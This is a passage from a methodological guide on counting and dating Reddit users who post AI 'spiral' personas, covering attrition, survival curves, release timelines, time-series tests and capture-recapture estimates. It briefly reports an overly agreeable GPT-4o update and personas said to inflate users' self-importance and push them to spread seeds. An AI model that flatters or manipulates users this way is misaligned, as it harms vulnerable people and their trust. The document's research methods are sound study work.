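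By September, the number of active posters has fallen by more than a third from its peak, while the number ever involved is still rising, though more slowly. Lopez didn't specify which number she meant by "still increasing." If she meant her list of cases, the increase is unsurprising, because a list of everyone ever seen can only grow.

Lopez writes that some people also stopped almost as soon as the phenomenon began, most often after the chatbot told too blatant a lie. So many more people probably started than stopped during the spring boom, and the August cooling could reflect fewer starts, more stops or both. She still found new cases that seemed to have begun after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7.

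Researchers should publish all four columns of a table like this one. The headline "1,420 spiralists" alone would lead readers to think 1,420 people are still posting, when in this example 870 of them have stopped.

### Half of the accounts

In November 2025, Mindplex reported that half of the users Lopez had followed no longer seemed active. Mindplex was summarizing a Rolling Stone article by Miles Klee, so the figure is Lopez's own observation, reported third hand. The summary doesn't give the number of users or how long someone had to be quiet to count as inactive.

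The 50% in CivAI's later article is the share of accounts that had stopped "spiral-posting", which is a different measure. Someone who now posts about football instead has stopped spiral-posting but is still active on Reddit. If both figures describe the same list and the same behavior, either hardly anyone stopped over the winter or as many people came back as left. The later article may also just repeat the earlier estimate.

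An account may go quiet because its owner has recovered or become bored. Moderators may have banned the account from the only subreddit it used, or Reddit may have suspended it. The user may have moved to Discord, opened another account or hidden the posts from their profile. They may also still be talking to the persona every night but no longer posting about it. Only the first of these is clearly a recovery, so the 50% figure can't be a recovery rate.

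A user who moves a persona from ChatGPT to another chatbot hasn't stopped either, even if the old symbols disappear from the posts.

Lopez found accounts because they were posting, so the list is also more likely to include people who post for a long time. Suppose that 100 people start each month, half of them quit after one month, and the other half continue for ten. Once the numbers settle, 550 people are active at any time, and 500 of them are people who post for ten months. A researcher who lists the active accounts will conclude that quitting quickly is rare, although half of the people who start do so.

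The best way to avoid this problem is to use an archive to identify everyone who first posted in a given month, including those who soon stopped. If that isn't possible, the researcher should measure each account's duration from its first persona post but include the account in the calculation only from the date they found it.

### Keeping track of the losses

The simplest remedy for new posts is to save dated copies. Most losses come early. When Reagle tracked more than 5,000 new submissions for 100 days, only a few were being deleted or removed each day by day 40. A sensible schedule is to check daily for the first week, weekly until day 40, and once more after day 100, by which time Reddit may have removed the posts of deleted accounts.

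It's too late to do this for posts from spring 2025, but the researcher can compare an archive with live Reddit instead. If an archive has 900 persona posts from May 2025 and 540 are still up, 40% of the archived posts are gone. The true loss is higher, because some authors deleted their posts before the archive could copy them. The researcher should make this comparison separately for each month and type of subreddit, since a single average would hide changes in moderation.

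For each account that disappears, the researcher should record the date and the evidence about why:

| Evidence | Record as |
| --- | --- |
| The user writes that they have stopped | Stopped |
| The account posts about other things but has posted nothing for a persona in 90 days | Probably stopped |
| The user announces a new account or a public server | Moved |
| Reddit has suspended the account, or the user has deleted it | Unknown from that date |
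| The account has gone quiet everywhere | Unknown from its last post |

The 90-day cutoff is a judgement call, and the researcher should check how much the results change with 60 or 120. Someone who normally posts every day has probably stopped if they are silent for three months, but someone who posts twice a year may not have. To deal with this, Cima and colleagues included only people who had commented every month before the ban, and required seven months of silence. Their rule is reliable but slow, and it would exclude most people who posted a persona once.

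Recent figures are always provisional. If people count as having stopped after 90 days without posting, someone who last posted in late November can't be counted as stopped until late February. A chart that treats these accounts as active will overstate activity in the latest months, while one that leaves them out will show a misleadingly sharp drop.

A survival curve can show how long people keep posting, even if some of them drop out of view. For each month, the researcher calculates what share of the accounts still under observation kept posting, then multiplies the monthly shares together. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimator. In the following invented example, all 100 people started in the same month, and accounts that drop out of view do so at the end of a month.

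| Month | Under observation | Stop | Drop out of view | Continue that month | Still posting overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 6 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 58% |

After three months, the researcher can still see 45 people posting. The estimate of 58% is higher because it assumes that the 16 people who dropped out of view would have quit at the same rate as everyone else, instead of counting them all as having stopped.

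That assumption is doubtful here. Moderators tend to ban the most persistent posters, who would probably have continued for longer than average, so the curve may fall too fast. People who delete their accounts are more likely to have quit, which would make the curve fall too slowly. The researcher should therefore also calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. The share still posting after three months is 45% if all 16 stopped and 61% if all 16 continued.

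The same approach works for the total. Suppose a search in July finds 400 active accounts, each belonging to a different person. By December, 180 of them are still posting, 90 have stopped, and the status of the other 130 is unknown. The researcher also finds 60 new accounts, 20 of which might be replacements for missing ones.

At least 240 people are active in December: the 180 who stayed and the owners of the 60 new accounts. The 20 doubtful accounts don't affect this minimum, because a person who has replaced an account is still active. The maximum is 370, if all 130 unknown people are posting somewhere out of view and none of the new accounts is a replacement. The number of new people is between 40 and 60.

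Among people the search could reach, the number active therefore fell by between 30 and 160, or 8% to 40%. The whole range is a decline, but it is too wide to show how steep the decline was. If the researcher had only compared 400 accounts in July with 240 in December, they would have reported the largest possible fall, 40%, without showing that it could have been as small as 8%.

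## Dating when people started against model and memory releases

According to most explanations of the 2025 boom in AI personas, a particular change to ChatGPT caused it. To test such an explanation, a researcher has to compare the date of the change with the dates when people started. These dates need to be accurate to within days, because OpenAI made three of the suspected changes within about a month. The release dates are public, but usually only the user knows when a persona began.

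### What OpenAI changed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The release date for memory of past chats, April 10, 2025, comes instead from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), an announcement that the company later updated. The release notes' entry for April 10 covers only the coming retirement of the older GPT-4, and the notes first describe the new memory on May 8, when it reached Europe. Relying on them alone would date the feature four weeks late.

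| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Who got it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o launches | Free and paying users |
| March 27, 2025 | GPT-4o update, described as more intuitive, creative and collaborative | Paying users first |
| April 10, 2025 | Memory starts drawing on all past chats | Plus and Pro subscribers outside Europe |
| April 25, 2025 | GPT-4o update that proved overly agreeable | Not stated |
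| April 29, 2025 | OpenAI reverses the April 25 update | Not stated |
| May 8, 2025 | Memory of past chats reaches Europe, off by default | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| June 3, 2025 | A lighter version of the same memory | Free users |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 starts to replace GPT-4o | Free and paying users, gradually |
| August 12, 2025 | GPT-4o returns as an option | Paying users |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Everyone, apart from some custom versions |

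Secondary sources often give different dates from this table. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* mentions an "overly sycophantic" release on April 28, but OpenAI released that update on April 25 and had withdrawn it by April 29. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) gives August 6–7 for GPT-5, while OpenAI gives August 7.

The end of GPT-4o causes the most confusion. CivAI's article says OpenAI retired it on August 7, 2025. That is roughly right for free users, but paying users had it back within five days and kept it for another six months. Keeman and Keeman (2026) write in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* that OpenAI restored it as the default for paying users, but OpenAI's note says only that they could select it again from the list of models.

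Keeman and Keeman also date the end of GPT-4o's API access to February 2026, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce no API changes alongside the retirement from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. On February 17, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave developers the version used in ChatGPT, but kept an older fixed version from November 2024 available. A user who ran a persona through the API could therefore have kept a form of GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT.

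Even a correct table doesn't show which model a particular user was talking to. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Many conversations with a persona are presumably emotional, so "GPT-4o user" is an unreliable label from then on.

### Lopez's argument for the March update

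Lopez considers the March 27 update the most likely main cause of the boom because of the order of events. She found almost nothing that fit the pattern before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been out since the previous May. A trickle followed in the first months of the year, and then "things really picked up right at the start of April", a few days after the update. Memory of past chats came about ten days into the boom and the overly agreeable update more than three weeks into it, so neither could have started it.

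She takes memory seriously as a rival explanation because users say it contributed. OpenAI might also have been testing memory on some accounts before the announcement, but she doubts that enough people had it to explain the boom.

If her date for the jump is right, the argument rules out the April 25 update as the original cause. It is a weaker argument against memory as the cause, because she places the typical awakening in "early-to-mid April", which includes April 10, and she hasn't published dates showing how many people started before then. The March update might also have made personas more likely to appear, while memory kept them from vanishing when the user opened a new chat. In that case, memory would have had little effect on the first few days of the boom but a large effect on how many people were still posting in June.

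### Other explanations for the jump

Some people believed that a chatbot had awakened before 2025. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, found that posts about AI sentience and posts of long, poetic AI-written prose both began a new trend on that subreddit in mid-2024. Lopez was looking for a more specific life-cycle, so this doesn't directly contradict her, but it does mean that "almost nothing before January" depends on how specific the definition is. A count of all persona posters would probably start earlier and rise more gradually than a count of spiral personas.

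Dating is also difficult because many users didn't get the March update in March. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that paying users got it at once and free users would get it over the next few weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI enhances GPT-4o with improved instruction following and more* reports the same. A free user whose persona appeared on April 12 might have received the update that week or still been waiting for it. If most of the people who started in the first days of April were on the free plan, the March update is a poor explanation for why they started then.

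Growth in ChatGPT's audience is a more serious alternative explanation, because it happened at the same time. OpenAI released image generation in ChatGPT in the same week as the March update, and Lazzaro (2025) notes in *OpenAI and Microsoft add new image generation and AI agent features* that the company could offer new features to hundreds of millions of users. If more people were using ChatGPT, more of them would have ended up with a persona even if the model's behavior had stayed the same. Image generation may also have made personas easier to present in public, since many of the accounts Lopez describes post AI-generated pictures with the manifestos.

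A smaller event fits the start of April even better. On April 1, OpenAI released "Monday", an irreverent chatbot personality that it withdrew a month later. There is no evidence that Monday caused spiral personas, and its style was nothing like theirs, but its timing shows how easy it is to find a release close to any date that month.

Press coverage probably explains little about early April. On the day of the March update, Willison (2025) complained that its release notes amounted to a single tweet. The overly agreeable update got far more attention at the end of April. That attention could have prompted people who already had personas to post about their personas, which might help explain the introductory posts that Lopez places in May. People who read that ChatGPT went wrong in April may also later remember their own experience as happening then.

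The boom could have happened without a trigger. If people mostly got their personas from other users' seeds, the numbers could have grown the way an infection does. For example, if two people started per week in early January and the weekly number doubled every two weeks, 128 people would be starting each week twelve weeks later. Someone reading accounts by hand would notice almost nothing at first and then see what looked like a sudden boom, even though the growth rate never changed. Plotting the weekly numbers on a logarithmic scale would help distinguish steady growth from a release's effect, because steady doubling appears as a straight line and a release that sped up the spread would make the line steeper.

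### Four dates for one person

To choose between these explanations, the researcher needs a date for each person. The true onset is rarely visible, so something else has to stand in for it. Take Orrin's user from the first section, and suppose that the account's history looks like this:

| Stand-in for onset | Date for Orrin's user | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account creation | June 2016 | Has nothing to do with the persona if the account is old |
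| First marker word | February 2021, "recursion" in a post about programming | Ordinary uses of the word |
| Self-reported awakening | "The second week of April" 2025, according to a post in June | Memory, rounding and missing answers |
| First persona post | May 6, 2025 | Comes after onset by an unknown amount |

The account creation date is the least useful date for estimating when someone started, because it is off by years for anyone with an old account. For the roughly 30% of accounts that Lopez thought were new, it mostly shows when the person decided to post, which the first persona post already shows.

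The date of a person's first marker word is a better estimate of when they started if the researcher looks for a rare symbol instead of an ordinary word. Even then, the date may be too early, if the person was quoting someone else's persona, or too late, if their own persona picked up the symbol after a few weeks. This method also gives no date for anyone whose persona never uses the markers.

A self-reported awakening date is the only one of the four that refers to the onset itself, but people often round these dates, and many never give one. Some users may also take the date from the persona, and a chatbot can easily invent one.

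The date of the first persona post is the best main measure of when someone started, because every account in the count has one and a second researcher can check it. If the user has deleted posts, the earliest surviving persona post may not be the first. The researcher should also record any self-reported start date, because the difference between the two dates estimates how long after starting the user first posted.

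Other posts can narrow the range. If Orrin's user asked on April 3 how to get better pictures from ChatGPT and spoke of it as an ordinary tool, the onset was probably between April 3 and May 6. Recording a range for each account, rather than a single date such as May 6, shows the uncertainty, and statistical methods for interval-censored data can use ranges directly.

### Why more accounts don't solve the lag problem

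The relationship between the dates is simple:

average onset = average first persona post − average lag

Suppose a researcher has 115 accounts, as many as Lopez recorded, and all 115 people started on the same day. Some posted within days and others waited weeks, with a standard deviation of 21 days in the time from starting to first post. The standard error of the average first-post date is 21 ÷ √115, or about 2 days. The 95% margin is about 4 days either way, which looks precise enough to separate two updates released 14 days apart.

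The average date of first posts isn't enough to determine which update coincided with the average onset, because the average lag between onset and first post is unknown. If the average first post is on April 24 and the average lag is 14 days, the average onset is April 10, the day of the memory release. If the average lag is 28 days, the onset is March 27, the day of the GPT-4o update. Both lags are plausible, and Lopez's account of an awakening in April followed by an introduction in May doesn't show which is closer. Collecting 11,500 accounts would reduce the standard error to 0.2 days but wouldn't help choose between the two updates.

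A smaller set of accounts with both dates would help more. If 80 people gave a reliable awakening date as well as a first post, and their lags varied by the same 21 days, the researcher would know the average lag to within about 5 days. But these 80 people may not be typical, since someone who remembers the exact date and celebrates it may also have been quicker to post. Dated chat logs from volunteers would be a good check on memory, though volunteers may also differ from other users.

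The onset usually comes some time after a user receives a release. In the Orrin example, the persona emerges over a long conversation, and a user who got the March update on March 27 might have had that conversation two weeks later. An onset on April 10 therefore doesn't show that memory caused it.

Lags also make a sudden jump in onsets look like a gradual rise in first posts. If 100 people all started on April 1, their first posts would be spread over two months or more. A sudden jump in first posts more likely means that something, such as a news story or a new subreddit, prompted people to post at the same time.

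The count is least complete for the most recent months. If half of all persona posters make their first post within 30 days of starting, a search that ends on August 31 will miss half of those who started on August 1 and more of those who started later. Anyone who searched in September 2025 would have found fewer people who started in August for this reason alone. The researcher can repeat the search a few months later or leave the most recent months out of the trend.

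### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series tests whether the numbers changed level or slope at a date chosen in advance. For new persona posters per week, the usual equation is:

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T) + error

Here Y is the number of new posters in week t, and T is the week of the release. D is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The number a is the starting level and b is the weekly increase before the release. The release's apparent effect has two parts, the immediate jump c and the change d in the weekly increase.

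For example, let a be 4, b be 0.5, c be 20 and d be 3, with the release in week 12. The old trend would have reached 12 new posters in week 16. The fitted line gives 12 + 20 + 3 × 4 = 44, so the estimated effect in that week is 32 posters. This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without the release, which no statistical test can confirm.

The researcher also has to account for the fact that a subreddit that is busy one week tends to be busy the next. Ignoring this makes the result look more certain than it is. When numbers are growing by a steady percentage, the equation should use their logarithm. Otherwise, ordinary exponential growth will look like an effect of the latest release.

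It is hard to use start dates to separate the effects of the March update from those of the memory release because they came only about 14 days apart. If Lopez's 115 cases were spread evenly over April to August 2025, about ten would fall in any 14-day period, and chance alone could easily make that six or sixteen. Weekly data would have only two points between the releases. A researcher would need many more cases, recorded daily, and would still face the lag problem.

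Researchers can check how unusual the result is by running the same test on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If 10 of 40 such dates produce a jump as large as the one after March 27, that jump is weak evidence. Placebo dates from 2024 make the test too easy, because there were hardly any spiral personas to count then and any date in spring 2025 will show a larger jump. Moving the date by a week or two is more informative. If April 3 and April 17 fit as well as April 10, the data show that something happened that month but don't single out the memory release.

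**Control communities** help separate the effect of a release from growth in users and interest. A control should have been exposed to the rival cause but not to the change being tested. If new persona posters rise from 10 to 60 a week while the number of people posting in r/ChatGPT rises from 1,000 to 1,500, persona posters have still risen fourfold after allowing for growth. Communities for other companies' chatbots can also serve as controls, because OpenAI's updates didn't change those models. They are imperfect, since users carry personas from ChatGPT to other models and seeds spread between communities.

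The staggered release of memory offers a better comparison. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025), the April 10 release left out the European Economic Area and the UK. The two explanations therefore predict different starting dates for different users:

| Explanation | Paying users outside Europe | Paying users in Europe | Free users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March update | From March 27 | From March 27 | Over the following weeks |
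| Memory of past chats | From April 10 | From May 8 | From June 3 |

If the memory release started the boom, first persona posts by paying users in Europe should rise about four weeks later than those by paying users elsewhere. If the March update started it, they should rise at the same time in both groups. The researcher doesn't need to know when each persona began, as long as the average delay between a persona's start and the first post about it is similar in both groups.

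The test would be difficult in practice because few accounts reveal both a country and a subscription plan, and trying to work out where people live raises the privacy problems discussed earlier. It is safer to use only what people have volunteered, such as a complaint that the new memory isn't available in Germany yet. European users also had to turn the feature on themselves, which would make any effect smaller and slower. If a European user got a persona from an American's seed, the start would also reflect the American's memory. Still, a few dozen accounts in each group might be more useful for this test than thousands of undated ones.

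### What studies of releases have measured

Several research groups have studied how Reddit changed around OpenAI's releases. None of them established when personas began to appear, but their methods and results are relevant to that question.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the subject. The researchers collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments, mainly from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and ran an interrupted time series with the break at August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 was released. They measured the average emotional tone of each day's texts and the share of those texts on each topic. In their interviews and survey, people with AI companions described changes by the companies as more disruptive than community norms, friends and family, or public opinion.

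Those outcomes can show that GPT-5 changed what the community talked about, but not how many people joined or left it. If 500 people post every day and half of them switch from love letters to complaints, the topic shares change a lot while the number of persona posters stays at 500. A single break on August 7 also combines the effects of removing GPT-4o with the effects of its return five days later.

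Lee and colleagues collected data between October and December 2025 from Reddit's lists of the highest-scoring and newest posts, each limited to 1,000, and then looked for more posts by the same users. This made ordinary posts from the autumn easier to find than those from the summer, so a weekly count of new posters from such a sample would rise towards the end even if the true number stayed the same.

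*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used a simpler design on a much larger scale. It started with 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits, kept those that named a single model, and compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5 was released, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. After GPT-4o was released in May 2024, posts in which people engaged emotionally with the chatbot as if it were a person rose sharply, partly because of its voice features.

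Rahimzadeh and colleagues also checked whether the length of the period mattered. When they shortened it to as little as 60% of the original, the changes in topics still correlated with the original results at 0.73 or higher, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on one choice of period. The check is less informative about timing. They note that long periods can hide short reactions, and that Google's periods averaged 104 days while some reactions to Gemini 2.5 lasted only a few weeks.

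Long periods would be even worse for spring 2025. A comparison of the 30 days before and after March 27 would include both the memory release and the April 25 update in the "after" period. Comparing two averages also can't distinguish a jump from a rise that was already under way, which is the main reason to prefer an interrupted time series.

The same study shows how much a release can change the size of the audience. Posts that mentioned only DeepSeek's R1 model rose from 119 before its release to 2,253 after it, about 19 times as many. A researcher counting some rare kind of post about DeepSeek would probably have found many more after the release, even if such posts had become no more common among its users.

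Dai and colleagues covered the longest period, analyzing 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. They measured the share of posts about each topic and fitted lines that could bend only at one of twelve major releases. This is a simplified interrupted time series that allows changes in slope but no jumps. To check whether the bends were due to chance, they refitted the lines to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend if it appeared in at least half of them.

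Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for therapy both began rising with the launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The trends for AI sentience and poetic AI-written prose changed on July 30, 2024, when OpenAI released a new voice mode. The list of release dates had none between these two, so a change that happened in June or early July would have been assigned to one of them. Dai and colleagues say they make no formal causal claims, partly because related releases came close together.

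Their method would have had trouble detecting a sudden change in April 2025. They averaged the data over 30 days, about twice the time between the March update and the memory release. They also excluded posts with fewer than two comments, and many persona posts get no response at all. The study is good evidence that interest in AI sentience and emotional use of ChatGPT grew before 2025, but it could have missed a sudden wave of manifestos on r/ChatGPT that drew no replies.

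In the week or so after GPT-5's release, r/ChatGPT had 4,898 posts that met the study's criteria, compared with a usual average of 125 a day. At least 406 of the 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement. Some of these people had probably had a companion for months and were posting about it for the first time. A count based on first persona posts would wrongly date their start to August, when the model they had been talking to disappeared.

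In Lai's study of the protest on X, 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August came from only 381 accounts, which is a reason to count people rather than posts in such weeks.

### Onset dates in the 185 reports

The only published set of onset dates for a related group comes from reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analyzed. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the reports through a form on its website between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026. It received 237 responses, and the researchers kept 185 after removing duplicates, empty answers and those with too little detail.

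Only 86 of the 185 reports included the month and year when the harm began. Relatives, partners and friends gave a date more often (53 of 90) than the affected people did (33 of 95). Most of the dates fell in the second and third quarters of 2025.

Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released both the overly agreeable update and the new memory feature in April 2025, but they caution that the pattern may merely reflect rising use of chatbots. They don't claim that either release caused the harm.

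The way the group gathered reports could also have produced part of the pattern. The form opened in August 2025, when harm from that spring was recent but harm from early 2024 was more than a year old. People who had recovered by then may never have heard of the group. Someone whose troubles began in January 2026 had only a few weeks to report them before collection ended. A form open during those months would tend to collect many onsets from mid-2025 even if the true number had been the same in every quarter.

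These dates also mark when harm began, not when a persona appeared. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. Someone who started using ChatGPT in mid-2024, developed a persona in February 2025 and lost their job in May might be counted in the second quarter, after releases that played no part in starting the persona. Many of the reports may involve no persona at all. The coders found clear delusions in 102 reports, and belief in AI consciousness in 47 of those 102.

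Quarterly totals can't separate the suspected causes. The second quarter of 2025 includes the memory release, the April 25 update and its reversal, and the later extensions of memory to Europe and to free users. The March update came five days before that quarter began, so most of any harm it caused would fall in it too. The third quarter includes the removal and return of GPT-4o.

Monthly totals would be only slightly better. April 2025 includes the first weeks of the March update, the launch of memory, and the whole period when the overly agreeable version was available. If all 86 people had started that month, the researcher still couldn't tell which of the three changes mattered, or whether any of them did.

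## Estimating the number of people from the number of accounts

A careful search for accounts that post AI personas still misses two groups of people, those who posted but whose accounts it didn't find and those who have a persona but have never posted about it. The overlap between two searches can help estimate the number of missed accounts but not the number of people who never post, which may be far larger, so a researcher should estimate the two separately.

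### Accounts the search missed

Capture-recapture estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two separate searches. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a new catch have marks.

Suppose a researcher reads the known subreddits and finds 400 persona posters. A colleague who hasn't seen that list searches the text of posts across Reddit and finds 300. Sixty accounts are on both lists. The subreddit search therefore found 60 of the colleague's 300 accounts, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all persona posters, then 400 is a fifth of the total, and the total is 2,000. As a formula:

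total = (accounts in search A × accounts in search B) ÷ accounts in both

This simple version tends to give too high a number when the overlap is small. Chapman's version corrects for that:

total = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1

For lists of 400 and 300 with an overlap of 60, Chapman's correction lowers the estimate only slightly, from 2,000 to about 1,978 (401 × 301 ÷ 61 − 1). With lists of 40 and 30 and an overlap of three, it lowers the estimate from 400 to 317.

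The two lists contain 640 different accounts in total, so roughly 1,340 are on neither list. The 95% margin of error is about 400 accounts either way, which covers chance variation in which accounts each search found but not flaws in the method.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If 120 accounts had been on both lists instead of 60, with the length of each list unchanged, the estimated total would be about 1,000.

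### When the method goes wrong

The searches have to be independent, meaning that an account's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. If a colleague starts from the first list and follows those accounts to new subreddits, they will keep finding the same accounts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the two researchers instead divide the subreddits between them to save time, hardly any account will be on both lists, and the estimate could be many times too high. The same happens if one of them searches for alchemical triangles and the other for romantic companions, because few accounts match both.

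The method also assumes that a search is equally likely to find every account. In practice, most searches are more likely to find people who post a lot. The invented example below has 500 heavy posters and 1,500 occasional ones. Each search finds half of the heavy posters and a tenth of the occasional ones.

| | True number | Search A | Search B | In both | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
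| Heavy posters | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 500 |
| Occasional posters | 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Everyone in one calculation | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 140 | 1,143 |

A single calculation for everyone gives a total that is 43% too low, while separate calculations for heavy and occasional posters give the right total. Researchers should therefore sort the accounts by how much they post before estimating. Real accounts don't divide so neatly into two groups, and the estimate for occasional posters has a margin of about 600 either way because only 15 of them appear in both searches. The estimate also leaves out any accounts that have no chance of appearing in either search.

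(Strictly, it's enough for one of the two searches to give every account the same chance. A random sample of posts doesn't do this, because someone with 200 posts is much more likely to be in it than someone with one.)

The population also has to stay the same between the searches. Suppose that 2,000 accounts are visible each time, but a fifth disappear in between and new ones take their place. Of the 400 accounts from the subreddit search, 320 remain, and the text search finds 15% of these, or 48. The estimate rises to 2,500, which is more than the 2,400 accounts that ever existed. Bans, deletions and replacement accounts make such turnover likely. Running both searches on the same archive download, with the same closing date for posts, avoids most of the problem.

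Finally, the researcher has to recognize when both lists contain the same case. Usernames make this easy for accounts, but people are harder to match because Orrin's user, for example, may be on one list under an old account and on the other under a new one. Missing 15 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 2,000 to about 2,670. Wrongly matching two strangers who run the same spore would lower the estimate. Accounts that don't belong to persona posters also distort it, so coders should check both lists for them before anyone compares the lists.

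To estimate people instead of accounts, the researcher should merge each person's accounts before measuring the overlap. If that isn't possible, the proportions from the earlier merging example give a rough estimate. Merging reduced 400 accounts to between 345 and 370 people in that example, so the total of 1,978 accounts would represent about 1,710 to 1,830 people.

With a third search, each of the three pairs of lists gives its own estimate, which makes problems easier to notice. If two pairs give about 2,000 and the other gives 900, the searches in that last pair probably weren't independent. Log-linear models can use the pattern of overlaps to adjust for this, although the estimate will still leave out accounts that all three searches would miss.

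Lopez's unpublished list of 115 cases could serve as one of the searches. A researcher who had finished a new search of the same months could send her the usernames privately, and she could reply with only the number of matches. If the new search had 400 accounts and 23 matched, the estimate would be 115 × 400 ÷ 23, or 2,000. The estimate would not be biased because she stopped recording partway, but it would be if both searches relied on the same directory. Checking the usernames would take her an afternoon, and the resulting total would be better founded than any now in circulation.

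### A few thousand people or a million

In the rest of this section, an affected person is anyone with a persona they treat as an individual, whether or not they post about it.

In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a reader pointed out that Lopez's estimate depends on how much a persona changes its user's posting habits. Most people write little or nothing online. The reader thought that more than a million affected people was plausible if they also post that little, but that a few thousand seemed about right if personas are good at turning their users into advocates.

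The disagreement is about one number in a simple formula:

affected people = people who post ÷ share of affected people who post

With 5,000 people posting, the total ranges widely:

| Share of affected people who post | Affected people |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,000,000 |

A better search of Reddit wouldn't help choose between these rows, because all of them have the same 5,000 people posting. The share also has to be based only on posts the search covers. Someone who posts daily about football but tells nobody about the persona counts as silent. So does someone who posts for a persona only on Discord, if the researcher searched only Reddit.

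### What the revived accounts show

The reader noted that many of the accounts had been inactive before the persona appeared, which suggests that it got people to post who otherwise wouldn't have. But the reader also noted that these people already had Reddit accounts, which suggests that they came from the minority who take part in online forums. Lopez replied with her rough figure of 30% for new accounts and agreed that the question needed more rigorous research, including interviews.

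There are other reasons to expect affected people to post more than average. Many of the personas' projects, such as seeds and manifestos, need an audience. Lopez thinks users act for their personas partly out of an inflated sense of importance that the AI encouraged, while another commenter thought the self-importance was probably there beforehand. Either way, people who believe they have a part in a new era have an unusually strong reason to tell others.

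However, all of this evidence comes from people who posted, and it supports a small total less strongly than it might seem to. Suppose that 3,000 of the 5,000 people posting had new or dormant accounts and the other 2,000 were already regular Reddit posters. If 1% of affected people were regular posters beforehand, and all of them later posted about their persona, the total would be 200,000 affected people. That is well below the 500,000 in the table but far above 10,000.

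Under the same assumptions, if the total were 10,000 people, only 100 of the 5,000 accounts would belong to regular posters, and the other 98% would have to be new or dormant. Lopez's description of the typical account as "sometimes long dormant" doesn't suggest a share that high. But the assumption that 1% of affected people posted regularly is a guess. If they were already unusually keen on Reddit and 10% of them posted regularly, the estimate would fall from 200,000 to 20,000. The estimate would double if only half of the regular posters ever mentioned their persona.

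The small number of subscribers to these communities is weak evidence against a million people having personas. Subscribing takes less effort than posting, so a large population of people who don't post should still show up as subscribers. Lopez recalled that the largest of the subreddits founded as dyads' projects had around 1,000 to 2,000 subscribers, and she assumed most of them weren't part of a dyad. If a million people had personas and even 1% of them had looked for others, that would be 10,000 people. But people with personas might have joined larger communities instead, or had no interest in other people's personas.

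The commenter also didn't know anyone affected, but that is weak evidence of how many people are. If a million people were affected, they would be 1 in 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Someone with 150 friends, relatives and co-workers who all use it would have only about a 17% chance of knowing one of them.

Asking affected people directly would be better, as long as the researcher doesn't find them through their posts. For example, Moore and colleagues could ask the 19 people whose chat logs they studied whether they had ever posted for a persona. If all 19 had a persona and four said yes, the share would be 21%, with a 95% range of about 6% to 46%. If 5,000 people were posting, dividing by that range would give between about 11,000 and 83,000 affected people. The estimate would be shaky, because some of the 19 had already told their stories to journalists and were presumably less private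 than most, but it would be the first based on a measured share.

### Asking people about their friends

Surveying chatbot users at random is expensive for something this rare. If 1 in 10,000 is affected, a survey of 10,000 users will include about one affected person. Asking each person about everyone they know covers far more people for the same effort.

*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, used this approach to estimate how common AI psychosis is. Alexander surveyed his readers without telling them the subject and got 4,156 responses. The main question was whether they or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis, and 1.7% said yes.

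Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in this circle, or 623,400 in total. Respondents reported 77 cases, which is about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael, and both results were within 0.1 percentage points of the known rates. This accuracy is impressive, but people know their friends' names and may not know what those friends say to a chatbot. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only cases severe enough for friends to notice.

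His stricter rate of 1 in 100,000 comes from respondents' descriptions of the cases. He could classify 66 of them and set aside six that didn't seem psychotic. The other 60 fell into four groups:

| What respondents described | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Psychotic illness before using the AI | 19 |
| Major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, odd new beliefs but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
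| No known risk factors, now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, 6 of the 60, meets the strict definition. With so few cases, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 46,000.

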